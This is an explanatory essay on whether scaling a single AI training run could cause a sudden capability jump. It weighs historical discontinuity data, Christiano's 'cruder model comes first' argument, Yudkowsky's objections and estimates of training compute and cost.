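# Could scaling up one AI model cause a sudden jump in capability, and would a cruder model come first?

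## Training runs, scale and what counts as a discontinuity

Companies build today's most capable AI systems, including those behind chatbots and coding assistants, by training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Networks trained with more computation have usually been more capable, so developers have kept making them bigger. This has led to a long-running dispute about how suddenly AI could progress. Some people expect that one developer could train a much bigger network and go from a modestly useful system to one that transforms the world in a single step. Others, most prominently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, reply that somebody will already have trained a cruder model, built in much the same way but smaller or trained with less computation. The dispute is partly about neural networks and money, and partly about what "jump" means. People who don't agree on a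 definition tend to argue about different things.

### How developers make a model

A model here is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. A model's parameters start out random, so at first it produces gibberish.

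A training run adjusts a model's parameters on data, a tiny amount at a time, over weeks or months, and ends with one trained model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a developer can increase it by enlarging the network, training for longer, or both. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, each of which is a working model that people can test.

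Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of text or other data. Reinforcement learning typically comes later. The model attempts tasks (such as maths problems), a procedure scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both stages use compute.

### Measuring the size of a jump

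AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

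AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example of how to calculate the size of a discontinuity in years. In the example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once has no discontinuity on this definition.

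AI Impacts' first illustration was computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has for decades played chess programs against one another and published their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from results. AI Impacts first read these ratings as showing a discontinuity in 2007 of a bit over five years of progress. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) revised this to a four-year jump in 2008 and found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts attributes the four-year jump both to a strong new program taking the lead and to the association moving some programs onto faster computers at about the same time, so the jump is partly an artefact of the testing.

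AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked systematically for discontinuities in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. It measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress the advance is worth, and calls it "moderate" at 10 to 100 years, "large" at 100 or more, and "robust" if the new point clearly breaks with a well-established trend. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and twelve had one that was both large and robust. Before this search, AI Impacts had verified around five advances worth more than about ten years of past progress, and thought such advances were rare on any measure people naturally care about.

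The researchers treat these fractions as something like an upper bound, because they picked trends that they suspected of jumping. Katja Grace, who led the work, wrote when the results came out that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that a trend had on average about 0.001 large robust discontinuities per year, or one in a thousand years of data. They accounted for around 14% of all the progress in the trends, so they matter more than you would expect from their frequency.

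The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Its author judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a "big" discontinuity at some point in their history, and guessed that perhaps four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These are one person's judgements after some quick reading. The best estimate this evidence can support is probably that roughly one technology in ten has a discontinuity at some point.

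The size of a historical jump depends heavily on the choice of trend line, which matters for applying these cases to AI. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace measures that as a jump of around 400 years of progress against a steady exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and against that curve the jump is only 11 or 13 years.

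Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity depends heavily on the choice of measure. By AI Impacts' estimate, nuclear weapons jumped ahead by about seven thousand years of progress at the previous rate in explosive energy per unit of weight, but showed no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Thresholds can also turn steady progress on one measure into a leap on another. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further year by year, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so their speed didn't affect the record for crossing it. Once they had the range, the record rose to about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Intercontinental missiles later caused a similar jump, and Grace points out that somebody tracking the range and speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted it.

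The investigation covered only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years. We can learn very little from two trends, especially since the image-recognition trend covered only about two years before AlexNet, the model in question, arrived in 2012.

### Three curves that people confuse

"Capability rose suddenly" can describe at least three graphs. The within-run curve plots the capability of successive checkpoints during a single training run. The compute curve plots the capability of finished models against the compute used to train them. The calendar curve plots the capability of the best model in existence against the date. Any of these can rise suddenly while another rises smoothly.

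Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100, and the only developer that matters trains a new model every two years.

| Year | Training compute (units) | Score halfway through the run | Score of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 40 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 4 | 70 |

A sudden gain during one training run doesn't by itself give the world a new capability. In the year 4 run, the model scores 4 halfway through and 40 some weeks later. Someone who watched only that run would report an explosive gain, but the finished model of year 2 already scored 30, so the world has gained ten points. A checkpoint halfway through a big run is not equivalent to a finished model trained with half the compute, because the developer chose the network's size and training schedule for the full run. Networks do sometimes learn a skill abruptly in the middle of training,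 for reasons that need separate treatment.

Among finished models, each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to the score, from the smallest model to the largest. This makes a finished model's score highly predictable from the compute used to train it.

Even if scores rise smoothly with compute, they can jump over time when a developer increases compute by a large enough step. Up to year 4, the best score rises by five points a year. The developer then multiplies its compute by a thousand instead of the usual ten, and the best score rises by 30 points in two years. That is six years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the two years that passed makes it a four-year discontinuity by AI Impacts' method.

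The same reasoning gives a general formula. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and compute has been growing by a factor *g* each year, then a run that uses *k* times the compute of the previous record, *t* years later, produces a discontinuity of

$$D = \frac{\log k}{\log g} - t \text{ years.}$$

In the example *k* is 1,000, *g* is about 3.16 (tenfold every two years) and *t* is 2, which gives 6 − 2 = 4 years. The number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds affects how many points the world gains, but not the size of the discontinuity in years. That depends only on how big the step in compute is compared with the usual pace.

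Soon after GPT-3 came out, a commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* made an estimate of this kind for real AI. The commenter estimated that the biggest projects then cost about $100 million and that a secret national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. At the rate training compute was growing in those years, the commenter calculated, such a project would be slightly under four years ahead of the trend. The lead is that short because compute was growing so fast. These figures imply that it was doubling roughly every three and a half months. If compute grows more slowly, the same 10,000-fold increase would put a project more years ahead.

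The commenter used this to distinguish two kinds of discontinuity. When a developer gets better results by spending more along a known curve, any discontinuity is in the spending, and outsiders can reason about who could afford it. A discontinuity in the technology would be a kink in the compute curve itself, where a little more compute adds far more capability than expected from smaller models. Another commenter objected that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps also came from sudden investment, and that a model could be on trend in predicting text while leaping ahead in, say, writing code. Both points seem right. People affected by the new model may not care where the jump came from, but forecasters need different evidence to predict each kind.

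Better algorithms also let a developer reach the same score with fewer operations, which shifts the whole compute curve. Researchers therefore often compare runs that used different methods by their effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A sudden improvement in methods works like a large step in compute, even if spending doesn't increase.

The compute curve describes models that somebody *could* train. In the example, nobody trained the models that would have used 1,000 or 10,000 units and scored 50 and 60. A smooth curve implies that such cruder models are possible, but not that anyone will have made them.

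### Fast progress and discontinuous progress

Fast progress means a lot of change per year, whereas discontinuous progress means a break with the earlier trend, which may itself be extremely fast.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) ("takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) illustrates this with computer-generated faces. In 2014, image-making networks called GANs could produce low-quality black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 they could produce nearly photorealistic ones, but no single project leapt far ahead, because each paper made small improvements on the last one and used more compute. AI Impacts observes that if AI sped up AI research and so improved itself faster and faster, that would not strictly be a discontinuity either, because each step would be only a little quicker than the one before, though people living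 through it might find it hard to notice the difference.

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively predicts that smooth progress would be faster than progress with a sudden jump. If AI improves gradually, people can use the AI they have at every stage to help build the next one, whereas with a sudden jump most of that help arrives near the end.

In the historical data, discontinuities and sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to occur together. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the start of a period of faster progress, so the earlier trend becomes a poor guide to what follows.

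This affects how reassuring the base rate is. AI Impacts counts a jump as a substantial discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of past progress, which makes sense for bridges and ships. But image generation went from smudged grey faces to near-photographs in about four years. If all that progress had come in a single paper, the jump would have been roughly four years, too small for AI Impacts to count as substantial.

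## The argument for a jump and the reply that a cruder model comes first

If big jumps are rare in technology, anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason to think that AI is unusual. People had exchanged such reasons for years, mostly in private conversation, until two written collections came out on the same day, 24 February 2018. Grace (2018) introduced the AI Impacts collection in *Will AI see sudden progress?* and complained that the debate had changed hardly any minds. Christiano (2018) went through much the same arguments in *Takeoff speeds* and rejected them. Grace didn't find them very compelling either, but she suspected that she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the question still gave a substantial probability to one project suddenly pulling far ahead.

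Many of these arguments are about AI in general, such as whether it will start to improve itself. The argument that one large training run could produce the jump is narrower, and in some ways harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require anyone to make a discovery.

### How one training run could produce a jump

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented the program AlphaZero in 2017. It started with the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, played against itself, and went from random moves to far beyond any human player within days. Its improvement over those days required more computing time but no new ideas.

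Human mathematicians can also improve without outside help. A group of them locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Some people expect that a general-purpose AI will eventually learn in this open-ended way, and that the first developer to make it work reliably will have a model that goes from mediocre to superhuman in a single run. The usual reply is that a method that works badly tends to appear before one that works well. The reinforcement learning that developers already use is arguably a limited version of this open-ended learning.

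The comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggests that a modest increase in brain size can greatly increase ability. A human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in design, but only humans have built nuclear power stations. If size explains most of that difference, then somewhere near the human level a slightly bigger brain can achieve vastly more. AI Impacts adds that brain size also correlates with intelligence among humans, and that fairly small differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some important abilities, such as inventing new theories in physics. Developers can also increase size much faster than evolution, which took millions of years to triple the size of a brain, because they can triple the size of a network by changing a few numbers and paying for more chips.

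Anyone who has a trained model's parameters can also copy them almost immediately, whereas a second human expert takes about as long to train as the first. A developer that trains one good artificial researcher therefore has as many as its computers can run.

Together, these points suggest a scenario in which a developer with a useful but unremarkable model starts training one several times larger. Over a few weeks, the new model goes from chimpanzee-level to human-level ability, much as AlphaZero went from beginner to champion, and ends up well above human level. By the end of the month, thousands of copies are at work. AI Impacts notes that some people suspect researchers already have the right algorithm. If so, only the hardware is missing.

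AlphaZero supports this story less than it seems to. The best chess and Go programs could already beat every human when it finished training, so its training run did not take the best available play from beginner to champion level. One could still argue that AlphaZero was a leap in playing several games with one system. AI Impacts had not investigated whether it was, and asks whether anybody had put much effort into that goal before. If nobody had, a sudden improvement would be less surprising. Christiano said in 2021 that people overestimate how far AlphaZero departed from the trend. He would plot playing strength against time or research spending, and allow for the change from lone programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail, so his account is closer to a prediction than a finding.

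### The model from six months earlier

Christiano accepts that a model can go from very bad to very good within days of training, but he thinks this has almost no bearing on how suddenly AI will change the world. He would compare the finished model with the one somebody could have trained six months earlier, not with a checkpoint from the first day of the new run. He argues that before anyone can train a really powerful model, someone else can train a slightly worse one.

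This is one application of his broader argument about AI. He argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as much impact. In a summary posted with the essay, he says this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. The reasoning usually holds because most technologies combine many small inventions and still work, though less well, without some of them. The arquebus, an early gun, did more damage than a crossbow but was slower to fire and much less accurate, and gunsmiths improved on it with muskets and rifles. A nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, so leaving out a component or two would not produce a bomb that was only slightly worse.

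A developer can train a neural network with a tenth of a larger model's parameters, or a tenth of its data, and still get a working model, so a cruder model is almost always possible. But it will come first only if somebody chooses to train it before the larger one, and it also has to be good enough to matter.

Christiano expects somebody to build a cruder model first because it would be profitable. If you can raise *X* dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months ago it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have had six months of "absurd profits" before you arrived. Similarly, if your AI would give you a decisive military advantage over everyone else, a rival could have spent less, earlier, to get a fairly large advantage and used it to take what you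 have.

If *X* is $10 billion, the earlier project costs $5 billion. It has six months before a better model replaces it, so it breaks even if it earns about $830 million a month after running costs. That is a small amount for something that radically transforms the world. At that rate, the early investors recover their money even if the model is worth nothing after the six months.

How much cruder would the earlier model be? Half the money buys less than half the effective compute, because chips and algorithms were also six months older. If the effective compute that a dollar buys grows by a factor *h* each year, the earlier project gets a fraction

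$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{h}}$$

of what the later one gets. With *h* equal to 4, an illustrative figure, that is a quarter. So the funding argument needs a model with something like a quarter of the effective compute to be capable of most of what makes the larger one valuable. If it can't do those things, there are no absurd profits and nobody has a reason to train it.

The argument also assumes that investors knew in advance, or at least strongly suspected, that the smaller run would make money, and that its owner could put the model to profitable use within six months. These assumptions are plausible in a fast-growing industry with several well-funded competitors. They are less plausible if progress comes from a laboratory prototype with no commercial use. An exciting result might persuade a company's board to fund a very large run straight away, before anyone had trained the profitable model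 in between. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, raised this possibility in 2021 among many other objections.

Christiano's wider forecast is that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and he imagines AI that produces growth of perhaps 50% a year arriving some years before AI that produces 100%. These changes would still feel fast to anyone living through them, but the forecast rules out a world that looks much as it did in 2018 until someone finishes an all-powerful model.

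Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate. In 2021 he also described a situation in which he would expect one. In it, people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day they become willing. AI would have improved gradually while it wasn't being used this way, and the effects of that improvement would arrive all at once.

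### What the copies replace

AI Impacts also has an entry called "Train vs. test", but its argument, which is about how many copies of an AI a developer can run, differs from the one Christiano answers under that heading. Building an advanced AI takes computation to search among possible designs, to train a particular system, and to run the result. People generally expect the search to need much more computation than the training, and the training much more than the running. A developer whose search succeeds must therefore own enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

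Suppose a training run occupies 10,000 chips for 100 days, and one copy of the finished model needs ten chips. On the day the run ends, the developer can use the same chips to run 1,000 copies. If finding the right design took a hundred such runs side by side, the developer has enough chips to go from zero to 100,000 working AIs of this quality overnight.

The reply is that these copies replace slightly worse software. AI Impacts compares an AI model to an audio player. A company that writes a better player can put it on any number of machines at almost no cost, but each machine already has one that is nearly as good. Nearly all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, so if cheap copying caused jumps, we would see them throughout the software industry.

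In the invented example, the developer could already have been running 100,000 copies of last year's model. If each copy of the new model does 20% more useful work than a copy of the old one, total output rises by 20%, just as it would with only ten copies. The number of copies matters only if the old model was close to useless, in which case running many copies of the new one suddenly produces a great deal of useful work. This is why AI Impacts thinks copying can amplify a discontinuity but can't easily create one. It says the copying argument rests on a confusion, though it is less sure about "Train vs. test" and acknowledges that it may have missed a stronger form.

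One possible stronger form of the argument involves human supervision. Suppose one person has to check the work of every ten copies of a model. A company with 500 qualified people can then use only 5,000 copies, even if it has enough chips to run 20 times as many. The first model that needs no checking can fill all the chips, so a small gain in reliability multiplies the company's output by 20. Christiano's reply to arguments of this type is that he expects humans to be adding only a little to a process's output by the time they drop out of it completely. In the example, the number of copies that one person can supervise would rise from ten to twenty to a hundred as models became more reliable. That seems plausible if reliability improves in small steps from one model to the next. But if one model needs all its work checked and the next needs none checked, supervision would limit output until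 the new model arrived, and output would then jump.

So copying doesn't settle much by itself, because the answer depends on how good the previous model was. The chimpanzee case is the main reason to think that model might have been nearly worthless.

### Chimpanzees, humans and what evolution selects for

Christiano calls the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. If the comparison holds, his reply fails even if a cruder model comes first. A chimpanzee is roughly a cruder version of a human in the required sense, with a smaller brain of similar design, but nobody would pay billions of dollars for its work. If the cruder model is like that, it will earn no profits and have no effect on the world, and the sudden jump will come with the next model.

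AI Impacts replies that natural selection favours physical and social success in the short term, rather than skill at the things humans are good at. It isn't clear that humans exceed earlier hominids by an unusual margin in that kind of success. Someone who set out to make a chimpanzee-sized brain good at human activities could probably have got something humanlike but somewhat worse. AI Impacts also doubts how much of the human advantage comes from individual brains, since language and the sharing of inventions may account for a lot of it.

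AI Impacts answers the brain-size argument with an economic point that resembles Christiano's funding argument. If adding hardware brings outsized gains, developers should have noticed and should already be using huge amounts of it. More hardware would therefore cause a jump only if the opportunity appeared suddenly, for instance because somebody had just found an algorithm that makes good use of it. AI Impacts calls the brain-size argument weak but says that further research could make it compelling. We would need to know which mental abilities are far stronger in individual humans than in apes, how much those abilities contribute to human success, and how closely they depend on brain size.

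Groups of humans can overwhelmingly outcompete groups of chimpanzees, but Christiano regards this as close to a lucky side effect of abilities that evolution favoured because they helped individuals. Evolution also doesn't select for long-run benefits, so it didn't make chimpanzees any good at science, even if science would eventually have helped their descendants. Humans are clearly better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but the gap is much smaller, and he suggests comparing it with the gaps between chimpanzees and gibbons or between lemurs and squirrels. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their models useful throughout. He thinks an AI at the chimpanzee's level, if people had optimised it for usefulness, would look nothing like a chimpanzee and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

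Natural selection can also go quite quickly from not favoring an ability to favoring it, as an animal's way of life changes. Christiano observes that something similar often happens while a single network is training, but he doesn't expect it to happen to the whole field of AI research.

He also makes a claim about probability, which he states in one sentence but which is worth spelling out. Call his account of evolution *S*. Let *E* be the observed leap from chimpanzees to humans, and let *J* be the hypothesis that intelligence is jumpy by nature, so that a small change in design produces a huge gain in usefulness even when designers are aiming at usefulness. If *S* would have produced the leap without any help from *J*, then the probability of seeing *E* when *J* is false is at least the probability of *S*. The probability of *E* when *J* is true can't exceed 1. So

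$$\frac{P(E \mid J)}{P(E \mid \text{not } J)} \le \frac{1}{P(S)}.$$

The ratio on the left is the factor by which the leap should multiply your odds on *J*. Someone who thought *S* 50% likely before looking at the fossils can at most double those odds. If they started at 20% for *J* (odds of 1 to 4), they should end no higher than 33%. But if they gave *S* only 10%, the factor can be as large as ten, and the same 20% could rise as high as 71%.

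The formula is correct, but the disagreement is now about the prior for *S*. Yudkowsky objected in his 2021 reply that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often don't deserve high priors. He has a point, since both Christiano and AI Impacts knew about the leap when they offered the explanation. Still, it is ordinary biology that selection improves what it rewards and mostly neglects the rest, so a prior of 10% seems too low.

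Yudkowsky's main reply is that this explanation overlooks what the leap shows about intelligence. He thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear power station requires mastering many subjects that our ancestors never faced. Evolution selected humans for things like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains turned out to be able to do nuclear physics. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many separate humans from chimpanzees. He concludes that some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up a huge range of new subjects at once, even though evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, and that AI researchers could come across an equivalent.

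Christiano's account seems right about why evolution didn't produce a useful chimpanzee, but it doesn't show that a useful one was available at every point along the way. Yudkowsky conceded that training a network by many small adjustments may really be different from evolution. He described the models of that time as general in a weirdly shallow way. GPT-3 could handle a wider variety of written problems than a chimpanzee could, but it was less deeply general. He also found it very plausible that the first AI with human-like generality will be weaker than a human. But he didn't think it follows that years must pass before something far stronger appears, especially if the AI's owner then gives it a hundred times the compute.

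The fossil record contains cruder humans. Yudkowsky's example is *Homo erectus*, which he calls a slightly worse human. It came first and lasted for more than a million years, but it didn't come close to transforming the planet. A smooth series of precursors is therefore compatible with a very sudden change in effects.

People with brains much like ours then lived for tens of thousands of years without cities or writing, which supports the suspicion that culture explains much of the gap between human and chimpanzee abilities. A nuclear engineer also draws on everything that people have discovered and passed on since. The implications for AI are unclear. A language model gets much of our written culture in its training data, so one that suddenly became able to use it properly might gain in weeks what took humans millennia. However, language models have made partial use of that culture from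 early on, which chimpanzees never could, and even a mediocre model can summarise books.

On balance, the analogy is a reason to take jumps seriously when an ability appears as a by-product of training that doesn't reward it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a company enlarges a model it already sells for the same work.

### Four premises

Applied to a single large training run, Christiano's reply needs all of these to be true:

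1. Somebody carries out a smaller training run first.
2. The cruder model that it produces is close to the larger one in capability.
3. Enough time passes between the two for the cruder model to matter.
4. The cruder model's effects are close enough to the larger one's, and visible enough, to warn people.

The four premises can fail separately. In the previous section's invented table of training runs, the developer went straight from 100 units of compute to 100,000, so the first premise failed even though capability rose smoothly with compute. The chimpanzee is a counterexample to the second, if the analogy holds. *Homo erectus* easily satisfies the first and third but fails the fourth. If each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. The remaining 34% is close to the one-in-three chance that Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff,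 but his figure covers every route to one, and the match is a coincidence.

The first premise is about economics, so a smooth compute curve can't establish it. The relevant evidence is what training runs cost, how fast developers have increased their compute, and whether any developer could afford to skip several model sizes at once.

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute. They test the second premise, but mostly for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data. People care about downstream tasks, such as writing code, so reports of abilities that are absent in small models and present in large ones test the premise more directly. Sudden learning within one training run is relevant to this premise only if finished models of increasing size show the same suddenness. Attempts to forecast a large model's scores from those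 of smaller ones also help, because they show whether the cruder models contain usable information about the larger one.

We can check the third premise against the record of frontier models, which gives the intervals between releases and the gains from one to the next, and against estimates of how long the most important stretch will take. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, starts from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. It estimates that AI able to automate all of them would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute, and that developers would make that increase in about three years. At an even pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 4.6 every six months, so the model from six months earlier would have between a fifth and a quarter of the current model's effective compute. There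 would be time for about six such steps, but for none if a developer made the whole increase in one training run.

Evidence about the fourth premise has to come from how people behave. Measuring what a cruder model can do won't settle whether its company will keep it private, whether regulation will keep it out of most of the economy, or whether governments will do very little after seeing it cause trouble. The relevant record is who found out when earlier models did something alarming, how soon they found out, and whether anyone changed their plans.

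## How large a step in training compute a developer could take

The first premise of Christiano's reply fails if a developer goes straight from a modest training run to an enormous one. The developer would need enough chips and a reason to skip the sizes in between. Few developers have either, although the richest companies today could probably increase training compute about tenfold in one step.

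### The price of a smaller run

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, debated this online in 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out. A commenter expected more events like the arrival of BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. BERT wasn't much better than the older networks it replaced on small datasets, but it gained more from extra data and compute. The commenter feared that a laboratory such as OpenAI would find a similar idea and put 100 or 10,000 times as much compute into it out of curiosity.

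Shah answered that a 10,000-fold step would be unprecedented. He also asked why the laboratory wouldn't first do a 100-fold run to check that everything worked, since that would add only 1% to the cost.

You can do the same sum for any spacing. Suppose the final run costs *C* and each run is *k* times smaller than the next. All the smaller runs together then cost

$$\frac{C}{k} + \frac{C}{k^2} + \frac{C}{k^3} + \dots = \frac{C}{k-1}.$$

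| Each run is smaller than the next by a factor of | All the smaller runs add | The last cruder model has |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% of the final compute |
| 4 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |

By Shah's argument, some smaller model very likely comes first. But a run that costs 1% as much as the final one produces a model with only 1% of its compute, and the second premise requires a model much closer to the final one. Christiano's funding argument, with the illustrative figures used earlier, relied on a model with about a quarter of the effective compute. Spacing runs a factor of four apart adds about a third to the cost of the final run.

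If a full training run costs *C*, a test run at 1/*k* of the size costs about *C/k*. Purely as insurance, the test is worth doing if it cuts the chance of wasting *C* by more than 1/*k*. For a test at a hundredth of the size, that is one percentage point, and any sensible developer would run it. For a test at a quarter of the size, it is 25 points, which is a lot to expect from a test. Caution therefore gives developers a reason to train much smaller, cruder models, but they will probably train ones close to full size only if they can sell them. Shah's argument therefore needs Christiano's to show that a cruder model of nearly the same size would come first.

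The smaller runs also take time. Suppose the developer does them one after another on the same chips, and the final run takes 100 days. A run a quarter of the size takes 25 days, if the smaller model can use all those chips efficiently, and a run a hundredth of the size takes one day. Either way, the cruder model is ready when the final run starts, about 100 days before the big model. For the third premise, that means a gap of roughly three months inside the company, about half of what Christiano had in mind, and possibly no gap outside it.

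Developers seem to experiment a great deal before a final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI training, found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Using an extra 11% or even 33% of the final run's compute would not be unusual for companies that already use more compute on other research and development than on the final run. However, three companies is a small sample, and many small experiments are not equivalent to one good cruder model.

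### What developers have done since GPT-2

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Step from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | about 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 300 times |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 70 times |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 times |

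*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI publication Transformer, equates a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with a million GPT-2 runs, which gives the figure for GPT-2. The other figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch calculates it from the chips used and the length of the run when it can. Otherwise, it infers compute from test scores. When Epoch checked the test-score method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

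Another participant in the 2020 discussion thought a hundredfold step in training compute entirely possible, because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had been almost that large. But other groups trained language models of intermediate size in the 15 months between the two. Language models were also catching up with the rest of the field. Epoch AI finds that they reached the scale of the largest AI models only around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release, and that compute for the biggest language models then grew more slowly, by about five times a year.

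That pace has been steady. Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3 would reach between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵. Grok 3 used 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is 1.9 years of growth at five times a year, and it came out 1.9 years later. By AI Impacts' method, the discontinuity in compute was zero. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still put growth since 2020 at about five times a year, with a range of four to six.

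At this pace, a hundredfold step equals 2.9 years of progress and a 10,000-fold step equals 5.7 years, before subtracting the time since the last record. A developer would have to beat the record by a factor of nearly ten million to reach the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Shah said in 2020 that he might write a post titled "10,000x compute is not a discontinuity", and by this measure he was right. He also wanted people who predict jumps to state them in dollars and compare them with current spending, which is good advice because a jump's size in years of progress shows little about whether anyone could pay for it.

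Each new number in OpenAI's GPT series had used about 100 times the training compute of the last, but GPT-5, released in 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used very roughly 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to better post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason through problems then made post-training far more valuable. For illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

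Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't use the new methods on a model the size of GPT-4.5 or bigger because post-training at that size needed more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had, with rivals pressing it to release something. OpenAI was in the situation that worried Shah's commenter, with a powerful new method and plenty of chips, but it did the opposite of what the commenter feared and applied the method to a smaller model first. This is only one case, and Epoch is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside.

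No comparable estimate exists for the models of 2026. Epoch's table of models above 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't include any, and in September Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published the number of operations or the length of the run. If 100,000 chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days, the total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra's chips are newer and faster than that rate assumes, so a total near 10²⁷ wouldn't be surprising, though this is a guess. That would be perhaps twice the total for Grok 4 and 15 times that for GPT-4.5.

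### How many chips a bigger step needs

Take Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the starting point and keep the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what one of Nvidia's H100 chips manages in training. For a run of 100 days,

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 100 \times 86{,}400}.$$

The largest AI data centre that Epoch knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. A training run 100 times larger than Grok 4's would need about 14 million chips, or 20 such sites, at a cost of $700 billion. A run 10,000 times larger than Grok 4's would need about 1.4 billion chips, or 2,000 sites, at a cost of $70 trillion, which is more than half of what the world economy produces in a year.

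A developer needn't count the full price of its chips as the cost of a single run, because it can use them again afterwards. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, on Epoch's figures. At the same prices, a run with 100 times the compute would cost $50 billion, and one with 10,000 times the compute would cost $5 trillion. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. A sudden hundredfold increase in spending would equal more than five years of growth at that rate.

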